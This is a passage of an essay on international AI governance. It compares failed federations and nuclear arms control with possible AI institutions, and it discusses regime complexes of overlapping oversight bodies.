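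The American states had also had both of these weaknesses in their union. Virginia accepted an equal vote for Delaware in the Senate, and Congress under the Articles depended on contributions from the states. The American states repaired their union partly because a large state outside it would have faced foreign powers alone, whereas Jamaica expected to do well by itself.

Singapore accepted 15 of the 159 seats in Malaysia's parliament, fewer than its population warranted, in return for control of its own education and labour policy. Its leaders then quarrelled with the federal government over revenue, a promised common market and the special position of Malays. Singapore and Malaysia separated in August 1965, while Indonesia was still waging an undeclared war on Malaysia. Riker claimed only that a union needs a threat to form, and this case shows that a threat may not be enough to keep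 one together.

The union of Egypt and Syria is the closest parallel to a project with one dominant member. Syrian leaders asked for the union, partly because they feared the communists at home. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, insisted on a single centralised state, dissolved Syria's parties and put Egyptians in many senior posts. Syrian officers were able to end the union because they still had troops in Damascus. Allies in an AGI project would have no comparable means of leaving if the leading country held all the chips and weights.

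British ministers and white settlers created the Central African Federation against the wishes of most Africans. Africans held six of the 35 seats in its first parliament. The federation's early economic growth did not win over people who had never agreed to join.

The legal scholar Thomas Franck edited the best-known comparison of such cases, *Why Federations Fail* (1968), which covers the West Indies, Central Africa, Malaysia and an East African federation that never formed. Franck found that shared language, economic benefits and similar institutions helped but were not enough to save a union. In the failed cases, leaders and the public were not committed to federation as a goal in itself. The leaders had joined to gain something else, such as quicker independence, and lost interest once they had it or could get it another way.

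Franck's explanation is hard to test, because the clearest sign that leaders lacked commitment to a union is that they let it fail. It also fits Europe badly, because governments joined the Communities largely for trade and security and stayed. One difference is that independence is a one-time gain, while French farmers and German manufacturers gained from the common market every year. Franck's warning applies to an AI institution because nearly all its members would join for safety, chips or money. Its founders would do better to supply models and computing power continuously than to provide a large benefit at the start.

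### What an analogy can establish

Nuclear weapons are the most common historical comparison in writing about AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them and argues that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ greatly. Researchers can learn from what failed and adapt concepts from nuclear policy, as they did when they turned the theory of nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each country could sabotage the other's AI projects. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

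Of these uses, the warnings come closest to evidence. One failure can refute the claim that a design always works, and one success, such as the coal and steel treaty, can refute the claim that states will never accept such an authority. But a single case can't show how likely either outcome is. Officials considered a bold plan in 1946, but this shows only that the plan was thinkable, and it failed.

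Hatz also reports limits that the researchers themselves admit: history does not show what would have happened otherwise, a single case may be a fluke, and the surviving records may be biased. Hatz adds that AI changes so quickly that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers have finished studying it. The review also has a selection problem, because it includes only works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and most writers who thought the comparison worthless would not have written such a work.

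### Many partial bodies

Some of the researchers in Hatz's review expect a "regime complex" to emerge without a founding moment. This is a set of partly overlapping institutions with no common authority above them. The UN's scientific panel, the Council of Europe's convention, the Shanghai agreement and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing are already the beginnings of one.

Such a system can start without everyone's consent. Countries can join the bodies they trust, try different rules and copy what works, and if one body collapses, the others remain. Bostrom likewise expects international rules to grow gradually around existing companies.

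Overlap can also catch mistakes. If three bodies each miss a dangerous model 40 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 6 per cent of the time. But if all three rely on the same test results from the developer, the figure rises towards 40 per cent. This is Rost's problem of linked failures, so overlapping bodies need their own evaluators and their own access to models. At least one must also be able to act on a warning. Overlap also has a drawback, because companies will prefer whichever body is most lenient.

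Nuclear history is the best evidence for this approach. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments built controls piece by piece. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force in 1970, and formed a group to restrict nuclear exports after India's test in 1974. Washington and Moscow also made a series of agreements with each other. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. But building these controls took decades, during which the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads.

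Governments can found a new institution and still rely on a patchwork of others. When Schuman made his proposal in 1950, Western Europe already had the North Atlantic alliance, the Council of Europe and an organisation that coordinated American aid. The six governments could confine their treaty to coal and steel because other bodies were dealing with defence and reconstruction.
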